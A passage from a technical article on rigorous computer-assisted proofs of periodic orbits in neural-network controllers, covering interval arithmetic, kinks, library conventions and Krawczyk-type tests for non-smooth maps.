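| 10⁻⁴ | 5.6 | 0.4% | 51 | practically zero |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.56 | 57% | 5.1 | 0.6% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.056 | 95% | 0.51 | 60% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.0056 | 99.4% | 0.051 | 95% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.0006 | 99.9% | 0.005 | 99.5% |

The independence assumption is wrong because successive states of a small wobble are close together, so a unit near its kink at one step is probably near it at the next. Still, the table may explain why reducing r* works so well, since each tenfold reduction removes nine tenths of the expected kinks.

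The reduction has to stop at Y/(1 − Z0 − Z2), which is roughly the error of the candidate. In double precision, rounding makes that error around 10⁻¹⁴ for well-behaved orbits. The quantities that Cyranka and colleagues computed from their orbits have interval radii of about that size. Their starting value of 10⁻⁴ could therefore be reduced by a factor of about 10¹⁰, and by more in a program that carries more digits.

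Cyranka and colleagues expect the method to work for almost all practical controllers, since the non-smooth points form a small set. That seems right for orbits with no special relation to the kinks, but orbits that have such a relation, like the running example with c = 0.5, are a problem.

### The orbit that touches the speed limit

Cyranka and colleagues list ten proved orbits for Landajuela's formula. Six use explicit Euler, with step sizes from 0.05 down to 0.001, and four use the semi-implicit scheme, with step sizes from 0.01 down to 0.001. The pendulum makes one full turn in each orbit. None is for the training simulator, which uses the semi-implicit scheme with a step size of 0.05.

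The shortest orbit has 28 steps and uses explicit Euler with h = 0.05. It starts at θ = 3.94871 with the speed at its limit of 8, so it matters how far the speed before clipping is from the kink. Recomputing the orbit from this state shows that the torque before clipping is beyond a limit at all 28 steps, so the controller contributes nothing to the Jacobian. One state lies 0.024 radians past the horizontal position on the way up, and another lies 0.030 radians past it on the way down, both well away from the formula's jump.

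The margin is smallest at the last step, where the speed before clipping is about 8.003, only 0.003 above the kink. Since the angle and speed both affect this value, the box passes if r* is below about 0.0018. A radius of 10⁻⁴ is well below this limit, but a radius of 0.01 would have to be reduced.

The recomputation also shows whether the orbit is stable, which the existence theorem does not. When the speed saturates at 8, small disturbances in speed disappear. But a small change in the starting angle grows by a factor of about 8.8 over one full turn, because a pendulum that starts slightly ahead crosses the top faster and gets further ahead. The product of the Jacobians therefore has eigenvalues of roughly 8.8 and 0, so the orbit is unstable.

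Cyranka and colleagues state that all the orbits they prove to exist are stable, because their search can find only stable solutions. But the search finds a run, and Newton's method then looks for an orbit near it, which may be unstable. The pendulum probably keeps turning anyway, because it reaches the speed limit again on every descent, but it doesn't settle into this particular sequence of 28 states. Anyone claiming stability should compute the eigenvalues in interval arithmetic, as Alonso Mozo and colleagues do.

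### Orbits that need a different step size

A periodic orbit in discrete time must return to its starting state after a whole number of steps. Cyranka and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a frictionless oscillator whose phase advances by h at every step. The oscillator returns exactly to its starting phase only if some whole-number multiple of h is a multiple of 2π. Otherwise the states fill the circle without ever repeating, although a plot of them looks like a cycle.

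When a proof at a fixed step size fails, they therefore treat the step size h as another unknown. This requires another equation, so they add a linear condition on the first state x₀ that fixes where on the cycle the orbit begins. The theorem then proves that an orbit exists for some step size in a tiny interval near the nominal one.

For the ten other pendulum formulas, the appendix lists 109 proofs, 57 of which use this fallback and leave the step size free. Some of the 109 may concern the same orbit from different starting states. The fixed-step proofs include five orbits of 35 to 38 steps on the training simulator, all for one formula. A free-step proof is weaker evidence about a simulator, because the orbit may not exist at the simulator's step size.

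All four cart-pole orbits for the large network are of the free-step kind:

| Scheme | Nominal step | Proved step | Steps in the orbit | Average penalty | Largest pole angle (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.01 | 0.009808 | 74 | −0.892 | 0.061 |
| Semi-implicit | 0.01 | 0.009821 | 69 | −0.914 | 0.052 |
| Explicit | 0.005 | 0.004972 | 141 | −0.899 | 0.058 |
| Semi-implicit | 0.005 | 0.004909 | 138 | −0.910 | 0.053 |

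The appendix lists the last two steps as 0.0004972 and 0.0004909. These must be misprints, since the theorem in the article puts both within 2% of 0.005.

The first orbit lasts 74 × 0.009808 ≈ 0.726 seconds. If the wobble takes about as long in the training simulator, where h = 0.01, it lasts 72.6 steps, which is not a whole number, so the orbit would not close. The article's theorem lists 0.01 as a proved step size, but the table supports only a step about 2% smaller.

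The four orbits are the harmless wobbles mentioned earlier. The pole never leans more than about 3.5 degrees, and the wobbles count as persistent only if ε is below about 0.04. They are interesting because of the size of the problem, since the network has 700 ReLU units and the longest orbit involves 98,700 ReLU evaluations. The proof succeeded, so some box around that orbit contains none of the ReLUs' kinks.

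### Simulation with intervals fails where the theorem succeeds

Interval simulation, the fallback for runs that do not close, failed for this network. Each step widens the box it receives from the previous one. Even for a one-line pendulum formula, Cyranka and colleagues needed numbers with at least 163 binary digits to follow one run for 1,000 steps, compared with 53 in ordinary double precision. That corresponds to the box widening by roughly 12% per step.

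The box grows faster with a wide network, because each unit adds up hundreds of uncertain inputs as if none of their errors cancelled. If the box grew tenfold at each step, a run of 2,000 steps would need about 2,000 decimal digits. Cyranka and colleagues found the large network's bad runs only by ordinary simulation and could not obtain rigorous penalties for them. One of these runs, with the semi-implicit scheme at h = 0.005, has a score of about −396,000.

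The stacked system avoids this, because each equation applies g only once and the interval errors do not pass from one step to the next. The matrix A, computed with ordinary linear algebra, accounts for how errors travel along the orbit. The same approach can handle a run that does not close, if an equation fixing the starting state replaces the closing equation. Hénot and Takayasu use the theorem in a similar way to prove that an orbit of a differential equation connects two different rest states. Cyranka and colleagues applied it only to periodic orbits.

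Interval simulation did work for the formulas and small networks, and it proved much worse behaviour than the wobbles. In the article's theorem, a cart-pole formula accumulates penalties of at least 2.66 × 10⁵ and 3.77 × 10⁵ over 2,000 steps, but the appendix lists about 26,700 and 37,900. The powers of ten in the theorem therefore appear to be wrong.

### What the average scores add

The proofs show that bad orbits exist, but not how much they matter. To gauge that, Cyranka and colleagues use average scores over 100 episodes. The formulas in the following table have coefficients tuned by CMA-ES, and the small networks have 10 neurons for the pendulum and 25 for the cart-pole.

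| Controller | Pendulum, semi-implicit (training) | Pendulum, explicit | Cart-pole, explicit (training) | Cart-pole, semi-implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | −165 ± 113 | −659 ± 461 | 334 ± 37 | 220 ± 97 |
| Small network | −157 ± 99 | −304 ± 308 | 333 ± 79 | 273 ± 129 |
| Large network | −149 ± 86 | −138 ± 77 | 383 ± 9 | 381 ± 9 |

Changing the integration method hurts the formulas badly, the small networks less, and the large networks hardly at all. Most of the sharp decline that the article reports when the step is halved occurs because halving the step apparently doubles the number of steps in an episode, and so doubles the score. For example, the large network's score on the pendulum goes from −149 to −298. On the semi-implicit scheme, the score of the formula in the table goes from −165 to −331, which is no decline per unit of simulated time. Landajuela's formula goes from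 −150 to −318, a decline of about 6% by the same measure.

Cyranka and colleagues conclude from these comparisons that robustness increases with the number of parameters. Two benchmarks and a few controllers of each type are weak evidence for that. The formulas and small networks imitate the large network and were tuned afterwards, so they differ from it in more than size. The search also found no stable orbit for the large network on the pendulum, but this doesn't prove that none exists.

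The benchmarks show that the method can handle hundreds of ReLU units over more than a hundred steps. They are a poor guide to how often it fails, because the tables list successful proofs but not the r* that each one needed or the candidates that the smoothness check rejected. The systems have two and four state variables and no contact between bodies, while the walking and grasping tasks common in robotics have many more variables, and their equations change whenever something touches the ground.

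### Later proofs

No one seems to have published a later computer-assisted proof of a periodic orbit for a large network controller. The closest work since then either proves that orbits exist in systems with no controller or studies controllers without proving that an orbit exists. Alonso Mozo and colleagues, and Hénot and Takayasu, refined and explained the theorem for smooth maps and differential equations.

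Rychlik covered the state space with boxes instead of using a Newton-type theorem, which establishes only that an orbit exists. His method is meant to show where a whole region of states ends up. His program follows every state in a square around (1, 1), and the number of boxes rises from 512 after the first step to 9,752 after the fourth. The added computation is manageable because his system has only two state variables.

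*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* is closer to the original subject because it studies cycles in trained controllers. It supports them with a numerical test of whether the controller's internal dynamics shrink volumes. Shrinking volumes is necessary for the behaviour the paper describes, but it does not mean that every disturbance dies out. For example, a system that shrinks disturbances at rate 2 in one direction and amplifies them at rate 0.5 in another still shrinks volumes. The test models the recurrent unit with tanh, which is smooth, so such a network would pass a smoothness check everywhere, and only the clips in the simulator would be left to avoid.

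## Making the software report kinks, jumps and division by zero

The periodic-orbit proofs relied on a program that stops with an error when a box contains a kink, jump or pole. Numerical libraries rarely do this by default. Most return a value, because most users want the calculation to continue. Anyone writing such a proof therefore has to know what each library does at these points and add any missing tests.

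### If-statements and intervals

In *Docs: how to handle branching?* on GitHub, a user of IntervalArithmetic.jl, an interval library for Julia, evaluated a function that equals x − 1 if x is above 1, and x otherwise. For the input interval [0.9, 1.1], the library returned roughly [0.9, 1.1]. That is wrong, because an input of 1.01 gives 0.01, which lies outside the result.

The program evaluated the condition x > 1 once, for the whole interval. The library returned "false" because part of the interval lies below 1, so the program used the else branch for every x, without any warning. Cutting the interval into smaller pieces can tighten a valid bound, but it doesn't correct an invalid one. With 1,000 pieces, the result was about [0.0002, 1.0002], which still leaves out the outputs between 0 and 0.0002.

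The library has since changed how it handles comparisons. In *[ANN] IntervalArithmetic 0.23*, two of its maintainers explain that comparisons in version 0.20 caused silent errors, especially in general-purpose code written for ordinary numbers. Version 0.22.6 added an error for undecidable comparisons and version 0.22.7 withdrew it, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of IntervalArithmetic*. According to JuliaIntervals' *Philosophy*, part of the library's documentation, a comparison now returns true or false only when that result is certain, and otherwise stops with an error. The user's example should therefore stop with an error. Testing whether the interval [1, 2] equals itself also does, because two numbers taken from it need not be equal.

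The maintainers planned no further breaking changes before version 1.0, and they released version 1.0.9 in May 2026 (Sanders, Hénot and colleagues, 2026, *JuliaIntervals/IntervalArithmetic.jl*). Cyranka and colleagues cite version 0.20.8, which predates the change. In that version, an ordinary if-statement would not have triggered their smoothness check. Anyone rerunning an old proof should check the library version and confirm that the program stops when given a box that straddles a kink.

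### Running both branches, or stopping

Kearfott handles branches with a function χ(s, q, r), which equals q if s is negative and r otherwise. If s is an interval containing zero, χ returns the hull of q and r, the smallest interval containing both. The user's function becomes χ(1 − x, x − 1, x). On [0.9, 1.1], its branches give [−0.1, 0.1] and [0.9, 1.1], so χ returns [−0.1, 1.1].

This is valid but too wide, because each branch also ran on inputs that belong to the other. Cutting the input at the threshold first is better. Then x − 1 on [1, 1.1] gives [0, 0.1], x on [0.9, 1] gives [0.9, 1], and the hull is [0, 1], the same as the user's hand-written fix. Cutting first also avoids evaluating a branch where it is undefined, such as the square root of a negative number.

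NumberIntervals.jl, another Julia package, has comparisons that return true, false or undetermined. Boost, a collection of C++ libraries, instead provides two functions for each comparison, one that returns true if the comparison certainly holds and one that returns true if it possibly holds. Using only one of them brings back the original error. On [0.9, 1.1], "certainly above 1" is false and selects the else branch, while "possibly above 1" is true and selects x − 1, which gives [−0.1, 0.1] and misses all the outputs near 1. A program has to call both functions and treat disagreement as a separate case.

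The simplest approach is to stop with an error when a comparison is ambiguous. Boost's ordinary equality test throws an exception when two intervals overlap, unless both consist of the same single number. An interval library on Hackage, the Haskell package archive, stops with the message "ambiguous comparison".

The right approach depends on the proof. The program can use the hull to bound the reward, but it has to stop in a Newton-type proof, because the hull would hide the jump that means the theorem doesn't apply.

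A library with strict comparisons can still miss a kink. If a programmer writes ReLU as "x if x > 0, otherwise 0", the program stops on [−1, 1]. If the programmer writes it as max(0, x), the program returns [0, 1] without reporting the kink, because the library evaluates max directly on the endpoints and doesn't check whether the interval is positive.

### What decorations certify

IEEE 1788, the standard for interval arithmetic, attaches a label called a decoration to each interval. The decoration records what the computation has established about the function that produced the interval. IEEE (2016), a draft of the simplified standard, defines five decorations. Most of the examples here come from JuliaIntervals' *Constructing intervals*.

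| Decoration | What it certifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| com (common) | Defined and continuous on a bounded box, with a bounded result | √x on [0.5, 3] |
| dac (defined and continuous) | Defined and continuous on the box | √x on [3, ∞) |
| def (defined) | Defined everywhere in the box | The sign function on [−3, 4] |
| trv (trivial) | Nothing | √x on [−3.5, 4] |
| ill (ill-formed) | The interval itself is invalid | [2, 1] |

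The result of each operation carries the lowest of the operation's own decoration and those of its inputs. The final decoration therefore shows that a problem occurred, even an early one in a long computation, but not where. In an example from the documentation, evaluating arcsin(√x) on [−3, 3] and on [0, 3] gives the same interval with the decoration trv. On [−3, 3] the square root already discards negative inputs, whereas on [0, 3] the square root is defined everywhere but arcsin receives values above 1. Finding the cause requires evaluating the steps separately.

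With the decoration com, a single interval evaluation can prove that a fixed point exists, without any derivative. For example, the square root maps [0.5, 3] into about [0.71, 1.73], which lies inside the starting interval, and com certifies that the function is continuous on [0.5, 3]. Together these guarantee a fixed point, which here is 1.

None of the five decorations certifies differentiability, so they can reveal a jump (def) or a pole (trv) but not a kink. For example, max(0, x) has a kink at 0, but on [−1, 1] it gets com, the strongest decoration, because it is defined, continuous and bounded there. The Python library pyintval presents its decorations as certifying the hypothesis that many computer-assisted proofs require. That is true of the fixed-point argument for the square root, but the Newton-type theorem requires a continuously differentiable (C1) map.

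Decorations also cover only the part of the computation that carries them. Octave Forge, which hosts add-on packages for GNU Octave, gives the example of adding a decorated [1, 2] to an undecorated [0, 1]⁰. The undecorated part includes 0⁰, which the standard treats as undefined, but converting that part to a decorated interval gives it the best possible decoration, so the final decoration can be wrong.

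### Pieces that the user defines

Taking a hull always reduces the decoration to trv, because a hull combines sets and does not correspond to a function of a single number. A function assembled from pieces therefore loses its certificate even if the pieces join perfectly. A December 2012 draft from IEEE illustrates this with

f(x) = √(x² − 4) if |x| > 2, and f(x) = −√(4 − x²) otherwise.

Both formulas give 0 at x = 2 and x = −2, so f is continuous, but the draft notes that the standard provides no way to determine this. A programmer who knows that f is continuous can set the decoration by hand. Automatic decoration of such functions might often give the right label, but nobody would have checked it. John Pryce (2012), on the working group's mailing list, compared this to certifying a care home without visiting it.

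Like the square root at zero, f has no Lipschitz constant near ±2, yet its correct decoration on [1, 3] is com.

IntervalArithmetic.jl has included a Piecewise type since version 0.22.23. According to the JuliaIntervals documentation, the user lists the regions with their formulas and gives a number for each boundary between neighbouring regions: −1 for a jump, 0 for a kink, and n > 0 if the function is n times continuously differentiable there. The default is −1, so an absolute value defined this way gets the correct range [0, 5] on [−5, 5] but only the decoration def until the user declares it continuous.

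Declaring a boundary incorrectly can lead to a false proof. The thermostat-like rule from earlier equals 0.5x + 1 for x < 1 and 0.5x for x ≥ 1, and it has no fixed point. On [0.5, 1.5], its pieces give [1.25, 1.5] and [0.5, 0.75], whose hull is the starting interval, [0.5, 1.5]. With the boundary declared as −1, the decoration def blocks the fixed-point argument. If the user enters 0 by mistake, the decoration certifies continuity, and the argument appears to prove that a fixed point exists.

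A program can catch this mistake by evaluating both formulas at the threshold. They give 1.5 and 0.5, which proves a jump. Overlapping intervals would not prove that the formulas agree, because the exact values inside them may still differ. Proving exact agreement usually takes algebra.

Piecewise doesn't make up for the lack of a differentiability decoration either. It treats a boundary as continuous whether the user declares it a kink or smooth, and the difference matters only when a program differentiates the function.

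### Automatic differentiation at a kink

The Jacobians in these proofs come from automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation as the program runs. At a kink, the library has to choose a slope. JuliaDiff's *What to return for non-differentiable points*, a guide for people who write derivative rules, recommends returning something useful and counts an error among the least useful options. For the absolute value it recommends 0, the average of the two slopes. Without a special rule, the result depends on how the function is coded. The slope at zero is −1 if the code uses −x when x ≤ 0, and 1 if it uses −x only when x < 0.

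This convention suits optimization, where the program needs some direction to move in. It does not suit a proof, where a wrong slope like TensorFlow's in the earlier example can do real damage. Take

max(0, x) − max(0, −x),

which equals x for every x and so has slope 1. If the library sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, the chain rule gives 0 − 0·(−1) = 0 at x = 0. A Newton-type proof for this function would start from a Jacobian with no inverse.

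Setting the slope at zero to ½ gives the right derivative in this example, since ½ + ½ = 1, but the wrong one in others. The expression ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(x) is zero everywhere, so its derivative is too. With slope s at zero, the chain rule gives s² − s, which is zero only if s is 0 or 1. So no choice of s is right for every program.

Such errors occur only at exceptional points. For the class of functions described earlier, Bolte and Pauwels proved that automatic differentiation returns the true gradient almost everywhere. *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* proves a similar result for functions made of finitely or countably many analytic pieces. Training usually works despite these errors, but a proof about a box needs the right derivative at every point in the box.

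If, for every state in the box, each operation receives an input at which it is smooth, then every step is differentiable and the chain rule gives the exact Jacobian. A box that passes the smoothness check meets this condition, so its derivatives can be trusted. Cyranka and colleagues describe automatic differentiability as the only requirement their prover places on functions. That requirement alone would not be enough, because automatic differentiation accepts kinks, so the smoothness check is essential.

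A program can return an interval that contains all the possible slopes at a kink instead of choosing one. For max(0, x) − max(0, −x) at zero, this gives [0, 1] + [0, 1] = [0, 2], which is wider than necessary but contains the true slope, 1. *A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians* (2022) proves that interval derivatives of this kind enclose the generalized Jacobian. These intervals are useful for theorems that allow kinks.

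A software update can disable a smoothness check that relies on an unintended error. In *IntervalRootFinding and Legendre polynomials*, a discussion of an older version of the Julia tools, a root-finder stopped with a type error when it had to differentiate |x| − 0.5 over [−1, 1]. Since version 0.22.27, IntervalArithmetic.jl has returned [−1, 1] as the derivative of |x| at zero, according to the release notes on Ecosyste.ms. A check that relied on the old error would now miss the kink.

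### Conventions for division by zero

Software packages also differ in how they handle 1/0. The map g(x) = x + 1/x has no fixed point, because a fixed point would require 1/x = 0, so it makes a good test.

| Setting | Value of 1/0 | What happens to g at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Floating point | Infinity (0/0 gives NaN, "not a number") | g(0) is infinity, and g(infinity) is infinity again |
| Interval arithmetic, divisor [−1, 1] | The whole line | The result is the whole line and proves nothing |
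| Interval arithmetic, divisor [0, 0] | The empty set | The result is empty |
| Lean | 0 | g(0) = 0, so zero is a fixed point |
| SMT solvers | Unspecified | The solver may choose 0, which makes zero a fixed point |

In floating point, if repeatedly applying g produces zero, the next value and all later ones are infinity, so a program that tests whether g(x) equals x would report infinity as a fixed point. NaN usually spreads through the rest of a computation, but C's fmin and fmax functions ignore it when their other argument is a number, so a clip built from them can turn the NaN from 0/0 into one of its limits.

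Interval division encloses the quotients that exist and ignores points where the divisor is zero. According to Docs.rs' *inari 1.0.0*, the documentation of a Rust library, 1 divided by an interval is the whole line if zero is inside the interval, a half-line if zero is an endpoint, and the empty set if the interval contains only zero. Zero divided by [−1, 1] is [0, 0], so the result looks normal even though the box includes the undefined case 0/0.

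These conventions can lead to an invalid proof in two ways. Clipping the whole line gives [−2, 2], so Landajuela's formula returns an ordinary-looking torque range even if the box includes the horizontal position. The empty set lies inside every box, so a test of whether the image lies in the box succeeds even when the image is empty. In both cases the decoration is trv and later operations preserve it, so the program should check the decoration before accepting any inclusion.

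Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Its standard library of mathematics defines x/0 as 0 so that division always has a value. This convention is logically consistent, and Lean can prove that g(0) = 0, but that proof applies to Lean's version of g, not to code that returns infinity. The library's theorems on the continuity and derivatives of 1/x still require x to be non-zero. A Newton-type proof therefore has to deal with the pole, though a simple statement about a formula's value might not.

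An SMT solver searches for values that satisfy a given set of formulas. SMT-LIB, the common input language for these solvers, does not define the value of x/0, so the solver may assign it any real number. To prove a safety property, one asks the solver for a violation. If it finds none, the property holds for any real value of the division, but not necessarily for infinity or NaN. If one asks for a fixed point instead, the solver can return a false one by assigning 1/0 a value that satisfies the formulas. The remedy in both Lean and SMT is to prove separately that no denominator is zero.

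### A smoothness check

The following pseudocode replaces ReLU, clip and division with versions that stop unless the whole input interval lies on one smooth piece. Here `low` and `high` are the endpoints of an interval, and `a` and `b` are the limits of the clip.

```
relu(z):
    if z is empty:                  stop
    if low(z) > 0:                  return z        # slope 1
    if high(z) < 0:                 return [0, 0]   # slope 0
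    stop: "possible kink in ReLU"
```

clip(z, a, b):
    if z is empty:                  stop
    if high(z) < a:                 return [a, a]   # slope 0
    if low(z) > b:                  return [b, b]   # slope 0
    if low(z) > a and high(z) < b:  return z        # slope 1
    stop: "possible kink in clip"

divide(y, z):
    if y is empty or z is empty:    stop
    if low(z) > 0 or high(z) < 0:   return y / z
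    stop: "possible pole"
```

All the comparisons are between ordinary numbers, so each is either true or false. They are strict because the theorem requires a C1 map on an open set that contains the box. If every input stays strictly on one side of its kink throughout the closed box, the map is also smooth on a small margin around the box.

The order of the tests also matters. Each function returns a value only after a test succeeds, and every comparison with NaN is false, so an interval with NaN endpoints makes the function stop. The empty set needs its own test because libraries often store it with a lower endpoint of +∞, which would pass the test for positive inputs.

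The software can handle an if-then rule the same way, running a branch if its condition certainly holds throughout the box and stopping otherwise. Square roots, inverse cosines, rounding and angle wrapping need their own versions of this check. The safest design keeps a list of permitted operations and stops at anything else, since one forgotten max in the simulator would defeat the check.

### False alarms

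Overestimated ranges can cause false alarms even in a tiny network. Suppose two first-layer units compute ReLU(x + 2) and ReLU(x + 1), and a second-layer unit takes the ReLU of their difference. For x in [0, 1.5] the difference is always 1. But interval arithmetic gives

[2, 3.5] − [1, 2.5] = [−0.5, 2.5],

which contains zero, so the program reports a kink that isn't there.

Cutting the interval in half is enough. On [0, 0.75] the difference is [2, 2.75] − [1, 1.75] = [0.25, 1.75], and on [0.75, 1.5] it is also [0.25, 1.75]. Both halves pass, and since smoothness is a local property, the map is smooth on the whole interval. In general, suppose the true input of a unit stays at least δ away from zero, and interval arithmetic overestimates its range at either end by at most K times the width of the piece. Then every piece narrower than δ/K passes. Here δ and K are both 1, so halving the original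 width of 1.5 to 0.75 brings it below the threshold.

Each equation for the orbit applies the one-step map to a single state, so the program can subdivide the box around each state separately. The 28-step pendulum orbit has two coordinates per state, so halving the box in each coordinate gives four pieces per state and takes 4 × 28 = 112 evaluations. Halving the box in all 56 unknowns together would give 2⁵⁶ pieces, about 7 × 10¹⁶.

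If the box contains a kink, some piece will fail however small the pieces become, so the program needs a rule for when to stop subdividing. It can evaluate the ReLU input at two points of the box. If the input varies continuously and is certainly negative at one point and certainly positive at the other, it is zero somewhere between them, and further subdivision is pointless. The prover should then shrink the box around the candidate.

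When kinks cancel, shrinking the box does not help, but rewriting the formula does. In ReLU(x²), the input to the ReLU touches zero at x = 0 without changing sign, so the program can neither rule out a kink in a box around that point nor prove that there is one. Rewriting the expression as x² solves the problem. Likewise, max(0, x) − max(0, −x) sets off the check at zero unless it is rewritten as x. Neither method helps the running example with c = 0.5, because its fixed point lies on a real kink.

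## Proofs that still work when the solution lies on a kink

With c = 0.5, the running example has its fixed point on the kink, at x = 1. The Newton-type theorem for smooth maps fails there at every radius, but the contraction theorem still applies. So a continuously differentiable (C1) map is sufficient for a fixed-point proof but not necessary.

For closed loops that stretch distances in some direction, there are also Newton-type tests that accept kinks, and tests that need only continuity.

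| Theorem | What it needs | What it gives | Running example, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction | The map sends a closed region into itself with a Lipschitz constant below 1 | Exactly one fixed point | Succeeds |
| Newton-type theorem for smooth maps | C1 near the candidate | Exactly one zero | Fails at every radius |
| Interval Newton or Krawczyk with Lipschitz matrices | A set of matrices that covers every pair of points in the box | Exactly one zero | Succeeds |
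| Interval Newton or Krawczyk with slope matrices | Continuity, and a set of matrices that covers every pair containing the center | At least one zero | Succeeds |
| Brouwer | A continuous map that sends a box into itself | At least one fixed point | Succeeds on [0.9, 1.1] |
| Topological degree | Continuity, and a non-zero degree computed on the boundary of the box | At least one zero | Succeeds on [0.9, 1.1] |

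The interval Newton and Krawczyk tests are usually stated for C1 maps, as in *An existence of simple choreographies for N-body problem*, which proves that certain periodic motions of several bodies exist. The proof of the tests uses the C1 hypothesis only to write the difference between two outputs as a matrix from a known set times the difference between the inputs, and this is also possible for a kinked map.

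### Lipschitz matrices, slopes and the generalized Jacobian

Kearfott, in *Treating Non-Smooth Functions as Smooth Functions in Global Optimization*, defines two kinds of set. A set of matrices is a Lipschitz set for G on a box if, for every two points x and y in the box, it contains a matrix M with

G(x) − G(y) = M·(x − y).

A slope set has to satisfy this only when y is a fixed point x̄, usually the center of the box, so it can be smaller. In the running example with c = 0.5, take the box [0.8, 1.6] and the center 1.2. The Lipschitz set is [0.5, 1.7] because the box contains both pieces. But a line from the center to any other point of the graph in the box has a slope of at least 1.1, with the minimum at x = 0.8, so the slope set is [1.1, 1.7].

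The generalized Jacobian supplies a Lipschitz set. *Inexact Newton method with feasible inexact projections* (de Oliveira and Ferreira, 2019) defines it at a point x using all sequences of points that converge to x and at which G has an ordinary Jacobian. Such sequences always exist because a function that is Lipschitz near x is differentiable almost everywhere near x. The generalized Jacobian consists of every limit of those Jacobians and all weighted averages of the limits. For ReLU at zero it is [0, 1], and for G in the running example it is [0.5, 1.7] at the kink.

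Where a function is C1, its generalized Jacobian contains only the ordinary Jacobian. Differentiability at a single point does not guarantee this. For example, the function x²·sin(1/x), with value 0 at x = 0, has derivative 0 there, but its derivative oscillates between about −1 and 1 nearby, so its generalized Jacobian at 0 is [−1, 1].

Lipschitz functions satisfy a version of the mean value theorem in which the matrix M in the equation above can always be chosen as an average of generalized Jacobians along the segment from y to x. An interval matrix that encloses the generalized Jacobians at all points of the box is therefore a Lipschitz set. Automatic differentiation can compute such a matrix by using [0, 1] as the slope of any ReLU whose input interval contains zero. At a possible kink, the smoothness check from earlier should return this interval instead of stopping, but it must still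 stop at jumps and poles.

Slopes are as easy to compute. ReLU is convex, so its extreme slopes from a center occur at the ends of the interval. For a center of 1 and the interval [−1, 3], these slopes are (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = 0.5 and (3 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 1, so the slope set is [0.5, 1] instead of [0, 1]. The program multiplies slope matrices to pass from one layer to the next. Ponleitner and Schichl (2018), in *Exclusion regions for parameter-dependent systems of equations*, state this chain rule for smooth functions, but it requires only algebra, not derivatives.

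If-then rules need more care. For a continuous function built from two branches, Kearfott's formula multiplies each branch's derivative by [0, 1] near the threshold and adds the results. One of his examples equals x² below 1 and 2x − 1 above. The branches join smoothly, and the derivative at x = 1 is 2. Because the formula lets the two weights vary independently, it gives [0, 1]·2 + [0, 1]·2 = [0, 4]. This enclosure is valid, but it contains zero, which is enough to make a Newton-type test fail. The hull of the two branch derivatives is also valid here and gives exactly 2.

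### The Krawczyk test with a set of matrices

As in the smooth proof, let x̄ be the candidate, A a fixed invertible matrix that approximates an inverse, and T(x) = x − A·G(x). For any two points of the box, the Lipschitz property gives

T(x) − T(y) = (I − A·M)·(x − y)

for some M in the set. Let q be an upper bound for ‖I − A·M‖ over the whole set, and let Y be an upper bound for ‖A·G(x̄)‖. If q < 1 and Y/(1 − q) ≤ r*, Banach's theorem applies to T exactly as before, and G has exactly one zero within r* of x̄. For a smooth map the sum Z0 + Z2 is one valid choice of q, so the earlier theorem is a special case.

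Slope matrices lead to a weaker conclusion by a different route. Rump (1997), in *Inclusion of zeros of nowhere differentiable n-dimensional functions*, assumes only that G is continuous. For a box X and a slope set **M** he computes

K = x̄ − A·G(x̄) + (I − A·**M**)·(X − x̄).

By the definition of a slope set, T(x) lies in K for every x in X. If K lies inside X, then T maps X continuously into itself, so T has a fixed point x̂ by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, and A·G(x̂) = 0 there.

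To conclude that G(x̂) = 0, the prover also has to know that A is invertible. Rump ensures this by requiring K to lie in the interior of X. If A were singular, there would be a direction in which A·G has no component, so T would not move any point along it. The point of X farthest in that direction would then stay on the boundary, which contradicts the requirement.

Haqiri and Poloni (2015), in *Methods for verified stabilizing solutions to continuous-time algebraic Riccati equations*, state both halves of the theorem together. The zero exists if the set covers all pairs that include x̄, and it is unique if the set covers all pairs in the box. The distinction matters in practice. Take a function that equals x − 1 up to x = 1.2, falls with slope −1 until x = 1.6, and then rises as 0.5x − 1. It has zeros at 1, 1.4 and 2. Seen from x̄ = 0, all its slopes lie in [0.5, 1]. With A = 4/3 and the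 box [−3, 3],

K = 4/3 + [−1/3, 1/3]·[−3, 3] = [1/3, 7/3],

which is well inside the box. The test correctly proves that a zero exists, and there happen to be three. The Lipschitz set is [−1, 1], which contains zero, so the uniqueness test fails, as it should.

The interval Newton test uses the same matrices but solves the linear equation G(x̄) + M·(x − x̄) = 0 for every M in the set, without a fixed A. In one dimension this means dividing by an interval. *A Dataset of Nonlinear Equations for Subdivision* (2026) describes the Krawczyk test as the popular choice because it is simple, and the Hansen–Sengupta version of interval Newton as more powerful. So if the Krawczyk test fails, the Hansen–Sengupta test is worth trying.

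### One neuron, with the fixed point on the kink

With c = 0.5, the function G(x) = x − g(x) is 0.5(x − 1) below the kink and 1.7(x − 1) above it, so [0.5, 1.7] is a Lipschitz set on the whole line. Take A = 1/1.1, the inverse of the midpoint. Then

1 − 0.5/1.1 ≈ 0.545 and 1 − 1.7/1.1 ≈ −0.545,

so q ≈ 0.545. From the candidate x̄ = 0.999, G(x̄) = −0.0005 and Y/(1 − q) = 0.001. This puts the zero within 0.001 of the candidate, which is exactly right. From x̄ = 1.001 the bound is 0.0034, more than three times the true error, because the test has to allow for the shallow slope although the candidate is on the steep side.

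There is no upper limit on r*, so the fixed point is the only one on the line. The same A and q also work for every other value of c. At c = 0.5000017, this test works with a candidate with three decimals, which the smooth theorem could not use.

In one dimension, if the slopes of G lie between positive numbers a and b, the best choice is A = 2/(a + b), which gives q = (b − a)/(b + a), always below 1. Negative slopes work the same way. The method also works for closed loops to which the contraction theorem does not apply. For example, if g has slope 2 below a kink and 3 above it, nearby runs move away from the fixed point, but G has slopes −1 and −2, so q is 1/3.

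The test can help even when the solution isn't on a kink. By the earlier estimate, a box around a long orbit of a large controller can meet dozens of kinks. The smooth theorem would require a smaller box that avoids them. With this test, we can keep the original box and assign the slope interval [0, 1] to each unit whose kink it meets. Each such unit raises q, so the test works best when there are few of them or their weights are small.

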